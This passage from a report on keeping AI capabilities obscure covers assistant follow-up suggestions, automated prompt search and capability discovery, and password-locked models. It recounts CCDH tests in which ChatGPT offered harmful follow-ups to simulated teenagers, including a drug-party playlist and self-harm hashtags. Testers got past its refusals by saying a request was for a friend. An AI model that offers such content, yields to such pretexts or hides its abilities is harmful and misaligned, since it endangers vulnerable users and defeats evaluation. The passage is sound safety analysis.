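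Legitimate security staff would read the same news and send similar requests, so not all of the increase would be misuse. New models also come out every few weeks, and a better model can attract more requests without any publicity about its dangers. A company could reduce this second problem by counting requests to a model that didn't change during the period. For Grok, xAI could also publish how many people made their first sexualised image through the button and how many by typing a request, which would help separate the effect of the button from the effect of seeing other people do it.

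## How assistants suggest their abilities and what the suggestions can give away

The button that X put on posted photographs showed people one thing Grok could do. Most assistants also make capability suggestions, such as example prompts, buttons and offers of further help, which cover a much wider range of abilities. An empty chat box doesn't show people what an assistant can do, and good suggestions are the obvious solution. But they can also reveal a hazardous ability to someone who wasn't looking for it, so a developer that wants to keep an ability obscure has to control what its assistant suggests.

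### Forms of suggestion

| Form | When the user sees it | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| Starter prompt | On the opening screen | The same few abilities to everyone |
| Prompt gallery | While browsing a collection of ready-made prompts | Many abilities, with wording that works |
| Follow-up offer | At the end of an answer | The next step in whatever the user is doing |
| Preview | While typing | Whether the model will do the task, and roughly how |
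| Unprompted proposal | When the user opens a file or a page | An ability the user had no thought of using |

A company can check starter prompts and galleries by hand before anyone sees them, but not follow-up offers and unprompted proposals if a model writes them during each conversation.

Previews are still mostly proposals. Min and Xia sketch a chat window where users could delete a paragraph from the outline of an answer before the model writes it. They also propose an extra cursor to show where an assistant working in a web browser will click next. Such previews would save ordinary users from wasted prompts. But they could also let a misuser find out which wording works without submitting a prompt, so developers would have to apply their safeguards to the previews as well.

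### How a system picks a suggestion

Suppose the part-time administrator of a small charity's website asks an assistant why the site has become slow, and pastes in a list of the software on its server. A typical suggestion system might then work like this:

1. The system collects her question, the answer, the pasted list and any record of what she has asked before.
2. A language model writes perhaps ten candidates, such as shrinking the site's pictures, setting up backups or checking the software for security flaws.
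3. The system ranks the candidates by how relevant they are and how new they would be to her.
4. A filter removes any that break the company's rules.
5. The assistant shows the top two or three.
6. The system records which ones she clicks and ranks similar ones higher next time.

The third step can be as simple as adding two scores:

score = relevance + *w* × novelty

Here *w* is the weight the company gives to novelty. In an invented example, shrinking the pictures scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.1 for novelty, while the security check scores 0.5 and 1.0. With a *w* of 0.2, shrinking the pictures ranks first, by 0.92 to 0.70, but with a *w* of 0.6 the security check ranks first, by 1.10 to 0.96. As the weight rises, the assistant suggests less of what people already do and more of what else it can do, including much that they don't want.

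Learning from clicks tends to reinforce the early rankings. If the security check never reaches the top three, the administrator can't click on it, and the system never learns that she would have. Clicks measure interest rather than benefit, so a suggestion that appeals to misusers can also rise in the rankings.

### Three systems and their evaluations

Adobe's assistant for its marketing platform suggests questions based on the current conversation and information about all users. People who know the users periodically study what they tend to ask next and why. In one such study, Shen and colleagues found that 30% of next questions expanded on a related topic and 11% followed up on the answer. Another 36% were unrelated to the conversation so far, so a system that looks only at that conversation can't be expected to anticipate them.

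During a conversation, the system gives a language model the latest question and answer, the user's earlier questions and the relevant documentation. It then asks the model for short expansion and follow-up questions. If a user has asked how the platform calculates a metric called profile richness, the system may suggest asking what happens if a company exceeds its limit.

Shen and colleagues tested the system on 250 real interactions. Ten people who knew the platform compared its suggestions with simpler ones that the same model had written along with the answer, without seeing the earlier questions. The annotators, who didn't know which were which, judged the system's suggestions better at helping users explore the platform in 33.4% of comparisons and worse in 23.2%, and rated the two equally good in most of the rest. They found the system's suggestions more useful in 35.4% of comparisons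 and less useful in 27.8%, though one engineer preferred the simpler ones half the time.

The annotators rated the suggestions modestly better. Shen and colleagues did not test whether real users click on them or go on to explore more features, leaving that to future work.

The ranking step is easier to see in an older system, because its designers wrote the rules themselves. *Snowy* (Srinivasan and Setlur, 2021) describes a tool for exploring tables of data through typed questions. The tool keeps a score for each column the user has looked at and for each of six kinds of analysis, such as comparing groups or following a trend. It ranks kinds of analysis with low scores higher, then picks columns with a strong statistical pattern, such as a high correlation, again favouring those the user has neglected. Someone who has compared film genres by box office takings might therefore be offered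 a plot of one website's film ratings against another's.

Srinivasan and Setlur watched ten people from a data analytics company use the tool, first for set tasks and then for free exploration. All ten found the suggestions more useful when exploring. One realised from a suggestion that he could switch his chart from totals to averages. Another thought the odds of the system guessing the right columns were "terribly low". The tool scored 76.5 on a standard usability scale, where 68 or more counts as good. However, that score covers the whole tool, and nobody used a version without suggestions.

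Both systems help most when the user can recognise a good next question. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself to help people who don't yet know what they want. Another language model plays the user, and each simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific. A user might start out wanting a poem about an animal, then discover through the conversation that it should be about a pet, and then about a cat.

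Simulated users can ask only for what they have already discovered. They discover a more specific wish when the assistant asks about it directly or shows them a draft that satisfies it, and several near misses can have the same effect. The assistant earns a reward for each reply:

reward = number of newly discovered wishes − penalty for length

The penalty is never more than 1, so a long reply that uncovers a wish is at least as good as a short one that uncovers nothing.

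Kim and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 examples each of creative writing, technical writing and drawing. In creative writing, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 39.0 for wishes discovered when it was only instructed to help users explore, and 45.2 after the full training. A Llama model showed no gain in technical writing (49.1 before training, 49.0 at best afterwards).

Models that mostly asked clarifying questions did poorly because the simulated users often couldn't answer. That result depends partly on the design of the simulation. A simulated user who hasn't discovered that they want a cat can't answer "What type of pet?", but a real person might think of an answer when asked.

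The test on people is more informative. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 75 paid participants to write a story, poem or essay with the trained model, the ordinary model or the ordinary model with an instruction. Of those using the trained model, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the ordinary model with an instruction. If the groups were equal in size, the trained model's lead over the ordinary model was one person out of 25. Participants with the trained model were also more satisfied with their writing and tended to finish sooner. The study suggests a benefit but had too few participants to show how large it is.

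### Whether suggestions widen or narrow what people try

Users may treat suggestions as a complete list of what an assistant can do, although developers hope suggestions will lead people to try more things. Srinivasan and Setlur cite earlier research in which people adapted to the suggestions they saw, even though the system could handle more varied requests. Partly for this reason, Srinivasan and Setlur designed their tool to vary the phrasing and topics of its suggestions.

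A model that writes its own suggestions may not vary them enough. Kim and colleagues report that the options their models offered were often too similar to help the simulated users. Some participants in the writing study also found the trained model's options "a bit standardised", and some found them overwhelming. Users of the ordinary model complained of generic writing and repetition, so it wasn't obviously better in this respect.

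None of the three evaluations can settle how suggestions affect the range of tasks people try. Everyone in the Snowy study saw suggestions, Adobe's annotators judged suggestions for other people, and each of Kim's participants did only one piece of writing. A better trial would hide suggestions from a random half of an assistant's users for several weeks and count how many kinds of task each half tried, including tasks that no suggestion had mentioned.

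If people rely on suggestions and stop experimenting, leaving an ability out of the suggestions may hide it better than showing no suggestions at all. It would be hidden from legitimate users as well as opportunists.

### Suggestions that lead towards harm

Ranking suggestions by relevance can go wrong when someone asks about something dangerous, because the most relevant next step may be dangerous too. Ranking by novelty can add to the problem because it favours abilities the user hasn't tried, which for most people include the hazardous ones.

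The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT. CCDH wrote 60 prompts about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, based on three invented 13-year-olds. It sent each prompt 20 times to a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Researchers read all 1,200 responses and labelled a response harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped resolve disagreements.

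In *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) judged 638 of 1,200 responses harmful (53%). Of these 638, 297 (47%) included follow-up suggestions, and CCDH says that "some" of the suggestions encouraged further engagement on harmful topics. Education Week (2025) reported that all of them encouraged further harmful behaviour, which goes beyond CCDH's claim. The 297 were about a quarter of all responses. These totals don't show whether harmful responses were more likely than harmless ones to include a follow-up suggestion.

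The researchers had scripted the prompts to raise dangerous subjects, so the test can't show how often teenagers receive such responses. A few prompts were fairly ordinary, such as one about foods that relieve stress, but many asked outright for something dangerous. The 297 follow-ups therefore mostly show what the model offered to people who had already raised the subject.

Some offers nevertheless added ideas. CCDH's researchers also talked to ChatGPT through ordinary accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and accepted offers they thought might lead to new harmful content. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports on more than three hours of these exchanges. ChatGPT volunteered a music playlist for a party with drugs, and hashtags to help a post glorifying self-harm reach more people. A teenager might not have thought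 of either. ChatGPT also often gave warnings and crisis hotline details.

The researchers got harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts through ordinary accounts, compared with 36 through the programmers' interface. CCDH suggests that ChatGPT's hidden instructions may make it more compliant. But in the account conversations, the researchers got around refusals by saying that a request was for a friend or a presentation, which could explain some or all of the difference.

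OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) claims that the change reduced responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The figure is OpenAI's own and covers responses to people in distress, not follow-up offers in particular.

CCDH had meanwhile repeated its test on GPT-5, using 120 prompts. The technology news site DIGIT reports that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses and GPT-4o gave 52. GPT-5 encouraged users to continue in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The difference in harmful responses could be due to chance, but the difference in encouragement is too large for that.

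A model that ends nearly every answer with an offer would score close to the reported 99% even if many of its offers were harmless. CCDH found follow-ups in 47% of GPT-4o's harmful responses in August but 9% in the retest, so the model, the prompts or the way of counting must have changed in between. In a statement quoted by Futurism, OpenAI objected that the retest didn't reflect its improvements of early October.

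MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports that CCDH attributes GPT-5's results to "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can instead of simply refusing. CCDH claims that this was less effective at preventing unsafe answers. A partial answer also leaves more room than a refusal for an offer of further help, which may explain the sharp rise in offers. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these tests are better evidence of how suggestions can go wrong than of how often they do now.

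Training a model to draw out half-formed wishes carries a related risk. Kim and colleagues warn that such a model might explore a vague harmful request and produce something harmful while helping the user decide what they want. They ran a small check on standard safety tests and found no significant decline, but say developers need to test more before releasing such models.

Their simulation also lets users discover only wishes that were in the tree from the start. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may form their wishes during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over them. This omitted case matters most for opportunistic misuse. For example, a former employee who complains to an assistant about his old firm may have no thought of attacking its website until a follow-up offer mentions the site's weak points.

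### Filtering what the assistant proposes

One remedy is to filter suggestions more strictly than answers. Search engines already do this with autocomplete, the list of possible endings that appears under a half-typed search. Google, for example, withholds predictions that are dangerous, hateful or sexually explicit, but people can still type the whole query and search.

This is a simple form of capability obscurity. It makes sense to treat predictions more strictly than searches, because a prediction may suggest an idea that someone typing the whole query already has. By the same reasoning, an assistant could answer a question about how computer viruses spread without offering to explain it to everyone who mentions a slow laptop.

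Filtering an assistant's offers is harder than filtering search predictions. Predictions are only a few words long and mostly resemble searches other people have made, so a company can block whole groups of similar phrases. An assistant can write a new offer for each conversation, and the words may be innocent. "Shall I make this more detailed?" is fine after a cake recipe but not after a plan for self-harm. The filter therefore has to consider the conversation as well as the offer. On a few subjects, a developer could turn off generated offers and show only one written by its staff, such as an offer to find someone to talk to.

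Leaving out a suggestion can also reveal information, as Bostrom warned of concealment in general. If an assistant ends every answer with an offer except when the subject is security, an attentive user may infer that the company is withholding something. The assistant can avoid this gap by offering something else instead.

### A filter that hides a security check

One of the suggestions the system drafted for the charity's administrator was an offer to check her software for security flaws. A filter that removes anything about finding flaws would block that offer. She would then shrink the site's pictures without ever learning that one of the programs on her list has a well-known vulnerability.

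The same filter would protect another small organisation from its former employee. He asks why his old firm's website is slow, and pastes in the names of programs he found in the code of its public pages. His conversation looks much like hers. Without a suggestion, he may learn that large pictures are slowing the site without realising that the model could help him find a way to break in.

Suppose 10,000 people have conversations like these, of whom 9,980 look after the site in question and 20 would misuse what they learned. If an offer to look for flaws prompts 5% of the first group to run an extra security check and half of the second to make an extra break-in attempt, it leads to 499 checks and 10 attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the filter prevents one break-in but also 499 checks. It does more good than harm only if fewer than one in 499 of those checks would have prevented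 an equally serious break-in.

These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on two of them, the success rate and the number of misusers. If a more capable model raised the success rate to eight in ten, the filter would prevent eight break-ins, and the threshold would be one check in about 62. If the success rate stayed at one in ten but there were 200 misusers instead of 20, the threshold would be one in 49. A filter that is too strict for today's models might be right for a more capable one, although a more capable model would also make each check more valuable.

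A developer can often improve the trade-off by changing the suggestion. The three below all concern the same website.

| Suggestion | What the administrator gains | What the former employee gains |
|---|---|---|
| List the security updates this software needs | She learns what to install | He learns which published flaws may still be open |
| Explain how an attacker could use one of these flaws | She sees why the update is urgent | He gets the outline of a method |
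| Test the login page for unknown flaws | She finds holes that no update covers | He may find a way in |

A filter could let the first suggestion through and block the other two. The administrator would get most of the benefit, because small organisations often run software with known flaws that a free update would fix. But she would miss any flaw in code that a volunteer wrote for the charity, because no update exists for it. The former employee would benefit less, since he would still need a method.

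The assistant could offer the third suggestion only to people who show that they control the site. Search engines already require owners to place a short code on a website before they can see certain reports about it. The administrator could do this in a few minutes without sending anyone her passport, and the former employee couldn't do it unless his old password still worked. This test is less demanding than the identity checks for restricted access, and it is more relevant because the suggestion should depend on whose website it is.

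Larger organisations would lose less from a strict filter, since their security staff know what to ask for. AI companies are likely to filter too much if nobody measures what users lose, because a harmful suggestion can end up in a newspaper, while the administrator can't complain about an offer she never saw. A company could keep a record of what its filter withholds and have security specialists review a sample. If most of the offers withheld in conversations about maintaining websites turned out to be defensive, the company could loosen the filter for those conversations and keep it strict for self-harm.

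## How automated prompt search and AI-run elicitation erode obscurity

Even if a developer filters what its assistant suggests, people can use software to find out what the model can do. In automated prompt optimization, a program searches for the wording that makes a model do best at a task someone has chosen. In automated capability discovery, a model generates the tasks as well. Both replace some of the skill and patience that elicitation takes, so an ability that a developer never mentions may not stay obscure for long.

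### A prompt search, step by step

To run a prompt search, a person needs a task, some examples of it and a rule for scoring the model's answers. The program then works in a loop:

1. A language model reads a few examples and proposes several prompts.
2. The program tries each prompt on many examples and scores the answers.
3. It keeps the prompt with the best average score.
4. A language model reads the examples that this prompt got wrong and proposes revisions.
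5. The program goes back to step 2, and stops when the score no longer improves or the budget runs out.

In symbols, the program looks for the prompt *p* with the highest value of

average score = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*p*, *x*, *y*)

where the sum runs over *n* examples, each with an input *x* and a right answer *y*. In the simplest case, *f* is 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't.

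Suppose a small firm wants a model to sort its invoices into supplies, equipment, services and travel, and its bookkeeper has already sorted 300. The program uses 100 to find errors and 100 to choose between prompts, and saves the last 100 for a final test. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) follows much the same procedure, with at most three rounds. The results below are invented.

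The starting prompt is "Sort this invoice into supplies, equipment, services or travel." With this prompt, the model misfiles 29 of the error-finding invoices. In 14 of those, it files a software subscription as equipment, but the bookkeeper counts subscriptions as services. A language model reads the errors and writes prompts A, B and C. The program keeps A, which still leaves 17 of the error-finding invoices misfiled, mostly ones that list several kinds of item. The language model then writes D, E and F, each of which adds something to A.

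| Round | Prompt | What it adds | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | | 70 |
| 1 | A | Count software subscriptions as services | 82 |
| 1 | B | Explain your reasoning before you answer | 76 |
| 1 | C | You are an expert bookkeeper | 69 |
| 2 | D | File a mixed invoice under its most expensive item | 91 |
| 2 | E | Two examples of each category | 84 |
| 2 | F | Translate foreign invoices first | 87 |

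On the invoices saved for the test, D gets 88 right. The search used 1,000 answers from the model. Nobody at the firm had to know anything about prompts, because the bookkeeper's past decisions provided all the guidance.

D probably did worse on the test because it won the second round partly by luck. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for this. Suppose a program tries *k* prompts on *n* examples, and none of them is really better than the original. The best of them will still look better by about

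(σ/√*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

where σ measures how much the difference between two prompts' scores varies from one example to the next. In one of their searches, *n* was 100, *k* was 9 and σ was 0.181, which gives 3.8 points. The winning prompt had gained only 1.3 points, and on new questions the gain disappeared. A searcher with few examples can therefore easily mistake a lucky prompt for a good one.

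### From APE to the methods of 2026

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model could write prompts about as well as people could, using a method called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). A model may fail with one plain instruction and succeed with another, so people have to experiment. APE gave a model five examples of a task, had it guess the instruction behind them, and scored its guesses. The best guesses did at least as well as human instructions on all 24 language tasks, with a typical score of 0.810 compared with 0.749. Further rounds of revision added little, so most of the experiments left them out.

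Google DeepMind's OPRO made the revisions more useful by showing the model its earlier prompts together with their scores, from worst to best. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tested it on school maths problems with Google's PaLM 2-L:

| Instruction | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way", plus a phrase about making sure the answer is right | 58.8% |
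| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

OPRO found the last of these. Few people would think of telling a computer program to breathe, or expect a 13-point gap between the two middle instructions. A search can use such differences without anyone having to explain them.

Many applications call a model several times, for instance to write a search query, read the results and then answer. DSPy (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) lets a programmer specify the inputs and outputs of each step. It then runs the whole chain on examples, keeps records of successful attempts, and adds them to the prompts as demonstrations. Within minutes to tens of minutes, GPT-3.5's scores rose from 33% to 82% on maths word problems and from 32% to 46% on questions that require several facts. The gains came partly from better prompts and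 partly from combining more steps. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which tunes the instructions and demonstrations for every step together. MIPRO beat the alternatives on five of seven programs, by up to 13% in accuracy.

GEPA, from 2025, learns more from each attempt than earlier methods, which mostly learned from a score. It also gives a model the full record of an attempt, including any error messages, and asks it to work out what went wrong. GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one example, unless another prompt makes it redundant. In the invoice example, it might keep F as well as D, because F may be the only prompt that gets a Portuguese invoice right. A later prompt could then combine the two.

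*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with others on six tasks. For the open-weight model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 9.6 points, compared with 2.6 for a later version of MIPRO. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, raised it by 3.7 points but used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. Reinforcement learning did better on one set of competition maths problems. This matters for obscurity because someone who only rents a model through a company's service can't freely retrain it, but can change the prompt.

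The result of a search is also just text, so others can copy it instead of running their own search. The same prompt can even help a different model. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts they had found with Qwen3 8B and gave them unchanged to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which gained 9 points.

In 2026 researchers began to give the whole job to coding agents, models that write and run their own programs. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, gave one a file of past attempts and asked it to write better instructions in a single pass. The agent counted errors across the file and found, for example, that a model had called one tool 284 times and that 123 of those calls were exact repeats. Its instructions raised scores on four sets of tasks by an average of 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA, and the pass cost about $1.60.

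In that comparison, Singh and colleagues limited GEPA to 120 scored attempts, fewer than it had in its own paper. The tests were small, with 40 to 50 tasks each. The coding agent's low cost is more striking than its lead, since it led on only two of the four sets when the competing methods got more data and could keep trying new prompts.

Using such a method takes less and less expertise. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that runs a version of GEPA from a written request. The user points to the data and asks the assistant to follow the listed steps until the prompt stops changing. The user still has to supply examples and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

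Automated prompt searches often find much less than the headline gains suggest. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) reports that GEPA added only 1.5 and 2.8 points to a hand-tuned prompt, and made it about four and a half times as long. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), some optimizers failed to find a better prompt in any of three tries. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) finds that the same kinds of edit help on some groups of tasks and hurt on others, so people can't simply memorise a few winning tricks.

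### Letting a model invent the tasks

Prompt optimization helps with an ability that people suspect a model has, but not with one they haven't thought of. For example, someone has to think of using a model to sort invoices before a program can search for a good prompt for it.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, automated that earlier step. One model, called the scientist, looks at a sample of tasks it has already tried and proposes a new one, written as a short program with instructions and a way to score the answer. A filter discards proposals too similar to earlier ones. Another model, the subject, attempts the task several times. The system records an ability if the subject succeeds consistently and a weakness if it fails consistently, and the scientist then proposes another task.

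With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, legal interpretation and creative writing. GPT-4o failed many of these tasks, so they don't amount to 1,330 abilities. It solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but couldn't reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat" in one go. Lu and colleagues put the cost at about $0.10 per task, so a whole run costs hundreds of dollars at most.

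The list was far from complete, since about one proposal in five was still new after 5,000 rounds. The tasks also depended heavily on which model acted as the scientist. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over the role, it produced 2,873 new tasks for the same GPT-4o, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. The search would have missed any ability that neither scientist tested.

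To check the system's judgements, Lu and colleagues showed tasks and answers to people recruited online, who considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly matched the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of passed answers that were good with the share of good answers that passed, and 1 is perfect. The automatic judge passed slightly too many answers, and agreement dropped on the tasks that people rated very difficult.

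One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight seems to be an error of this kind. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views, and it described a square pyramid with a height of 3 units and a total height of 5. The recruited people may also have made mistakes on very difficult tasks, so we can't tell from the drop in agreement which side was wrong. Either way, the system is least reliable on difficult tasks, which probably include most of those involving the hazardous abilities that worry developers.

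The experiments also covered only single written exchanges with models from 2024. They would not have revealed an ability like Claude Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software, which depends on using tools over many steps. A newer model could presumably propose harder tasks and test them with tools, which Lu and colleagues suggest as future work.

Developers could use such a system to find abilities they had missed. Lu and colleagues recommend it as an addition to ordinary tests, and it can write a report of what it finds. But outsiders can run it too, and Lu and colleagues have published their code and records. The former employee with a grudge won't spend an evening mapping a model's abilities, but he might well read a list that an enthusiast posts a week after its release.

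### Whether newer models need less careful prompting

Prompt searches would matter less if models understood what people wanted from a plain request. The evidence that newer models do is mixed, though many people believe it.

In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested older and newer models on 195 programming tasks, using different styles of prompt. Compared with a plain request, adding two examples to the prompt helped GPT-3.5 Turbo solve about 10% more tasks, but GPT-4o only about 3% more. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models increasingly have the benefits of careful prompting built in.

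The results don't support that very well. With a plain request, GPT-4o solved about 83 tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 82, so the newer model was hardly better at working out what people wanted. Examples helped GPT-4o less mainly because it did worse with them than GPT-3.5 Turbo, solving 85 tasks compared with the older model's 90. Showing GPT-4o both good and bad reasoning still helped it solve about 9% more. In the Qwen family, by contrast, examples hurt the older model and helped the newer one. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

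*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares GPT-4o with GPT-5 and argues that detailed instructions can hinder a stronger model. It also warns that a good prompt for one may not suit the other. Prompting advice, including any that misusers share, therefore goes out of date.

Better evidence comes from two tests of GEPA on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. In 2025 GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score from 42% to 62%. In October 2026 Giummarra and colleagues tried it on two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, starting from a one-line prompt, and neither improved. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2025 system had to find the articles itself, whereas Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with each question. Still, this result would be expected if newer models handle such questions well without special instructions.

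On competition maths, the same search still raised Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8%. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from putting answers in the format the scoring program expected, which a human reader wouldn't have needed. Careful instructions also still matter for longer jobs. Singh and colleagues got their 16.6-point gain on GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, though with its reasoning switched off.

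Prompting skill seems to be losing value, though less for long tasks with tools than for short, clear questions. This narrows what Subramonyam and colleagues call the instruction gap, the difficulty of putting a plan into words. It helps the volunteer who maintains free software and the former employee equally, once either thinks to ask.

When prompting gets easier, hiding an ability can at first prevent more misuse. In the earlier invented calculation, 2% of 10,000 opportunists thought of the ability when it was hidden, 20% thought of it when it was visible, and 10% of those who thought of it succeeded, so hiding it prevented 180 successes. If better models let 30% succeed, hiding it prevents 540. Legitimate users also lose more, because more of those who miss the ability could have used it successfully.

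Wider awareness has the opposite effect. If published lists of abilities raised the share of people who think of a hidden one from 2% to 15%, hiding it would prevent only 150 successes, even with the higher success rate. How much hiding an ability helps therefore depends more on whether people hear about it than on how hard it is to use.

### Tasks without a cheap score

The invoice search worked because the program could check each answer against the bookkeeper's in an instant. Many harmful projects offer nothing comparable.

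The difficulty of scoring attempts limits automated prompt search most clearly in laboratory work. The smallest of Agrawal and colleagues' searches used 1,839 scored attempts, which would take 35 years at the bench if each took a week and they were done one at a time. Singh and colleagues' method can work from a file of 35 attempts, but those would still take eight months, and each would require buying materials and interpreting a result. Novices in the Boston laboratory trial often couldn't tell that a model had recommended the wrong materials, so they could not have scored attempts reliably.

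Someone could ask another model to score the answers, which takes seconds. The search would then find prompts whose answers get high scores, whether or not those answers work. If the scoring model is too generous on difficult tasks, it would give high scores to confident mistakes, and the searcher would discover the mistakes only by doing the experiment.

Even an accurate score can misdirect a prompt search, because the search program improves whatever the score measures. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA expanded a 5-line prompt to 195 lines on a set of command-line tasks. Much of the new text was fixes for particular tasks, including exact phrases that the scoring program looked for. Such a prompt may score well without helping much with a new problem.

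*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested three optimizers on tasks whose prompts also set requirements that the score did not measure, such as an output format. On HotpotQA, the optimized prompts raised accuracy by 21 to 34 points. They also led the model to reason at length before answering, so 13.9% to 47.0% of responses hit a length limit before giving an answer. Raising the limit solved the problem. A person using the prompt would have noticed the cut-off answers at once, but the score did not reflect them.

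Social tasks are harder to score because people disagree and respond slowly. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers wanted a model to endorse people's actions about as often as human advisers do, instead of flattering them. They had 1,000 human answers to learn from and another 1,000 to check against. After about 8,000 scored attempts, GEPA's prompt search had found no instruction better than the original. Scoring was quick in this case, but either no prompt could produce the behaviour or the search couldn't find one.

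Some social harms do give quick feedback. A person who sends thousands of fraudulent messages can count the replies, but those replies come from real people, who may also report the messages to their bank or the police.

### Cost and the risk of being noticed

Cost is a weak obstacle for tasks that are cheap to score. On the chess benchmark, 141 searches and 24 baseline tests cost around $800 in total, or about $5 each. Longer tasks cost more because each attempt may involve many steps, but a well-funded group could easily pay for them.

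A prompt search may also attract attention, because it can send an AI company hundreds of requests that differ only in their instructions, and a system that compares requests over time could spot the pattern. A firm tuning a prompt for its invoices produces the same pattern, so the AI company would have to look at the content of the requests to identify a hazardous search. Outsiders don't know how often companies catch searches this way.

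A company can't monitor a search that someone runs on an open-weight model at home, and it has less activity to detect when a coding agent can learn from a few dozen attempts instead of thousands. Monitoring is therefore most likely to catch people who search clumsily on a commercial service, and they are probably more often opportunists than skilled adversaries.

### Where obscurity should fade first

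How long an ability stays obscure should depend largely on how quickly and privately someone can tell whether a prompt has worked.

| Kind of ability | How the searcher checks a result | Time for one check | How fast obscurity should fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, puzzles, programming | Compares the answer or runs a test | Seconds | Fastest |
| Finding flaws in software the searcher can run | Sees whether the program fails | Seconds to hours | Fast |
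| Persuasion and fraud | Waits for people to respond | Hours to weeks | More slowly |
| Hands-on laboratory work | Does the experiment | Days to months | Slowest |

This ranking is an inference from how the searches work, since none of these studies measured how long a hidden ability stayed hidden. It also applies only to searches by people who already suspect that an ability exists. Even an easily checked ability can stay obscure for a long time if nobody thinks of it. News coverage can also quickly make an ability widely known, even if it is difficult to check.

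A single project can also span several rows. In a laboratory project, a search could work well on written questions with known answers but not on manual steps. Models also improve without anyone searching for prompts. If next year's model gives a beginner correct advice in reply to a plain question, the lack of an easily computed score won't matter for that part of the project.

A developer can test how well silence would hide an ability. It could give an ordinary prompt optimizer a one-line starting prompt and a $50 budget, then compare the result with the best that the developer's own testers achieved. If the optimizer comes close, silence will do little to stop anyone who thinks to look for the ability. If it falls far short, the ability may stay out of most people's reach for a while, though the developer should repeat the test whenever better optimizers or models appear.

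## What skilled people find without being told

Opponents of obscurity say that skilled adversaries will think to look for a hazardous ability, and will find it, whether or not the developer mentions it. Researchers have tested part of this claim by hiding abilities in models and trying to recover them. Developers' reports on hackers and other offenders give some idea of what such people do in practice.

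### Locking an ability behind a password

Researchers know of few natural cases in which a model has an ability but fails to show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore created their own. They trained a model that was good at a task, such as programming, to imitate the answers of a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Testers without the password saw only the weaker performance, but the researchers knew how much better the model could do.

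Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, which are sample problems with good answers. For tasks with long answers, such as coding or maths problems, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less for the model to learn from than a full solution.

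Training on demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Someone who can retrain a model might therefore unlock a hazardous subject without expert answers about it. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked wasn't very effective, so this approach may fail if a developer locks only the hazardous subject.

Recovery was less successful when the researchers lacked good demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model stayed well below its real level, no matter how many of them the researchers used. On a task that involved explaining faults in code, even correct explanations weren't enough, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

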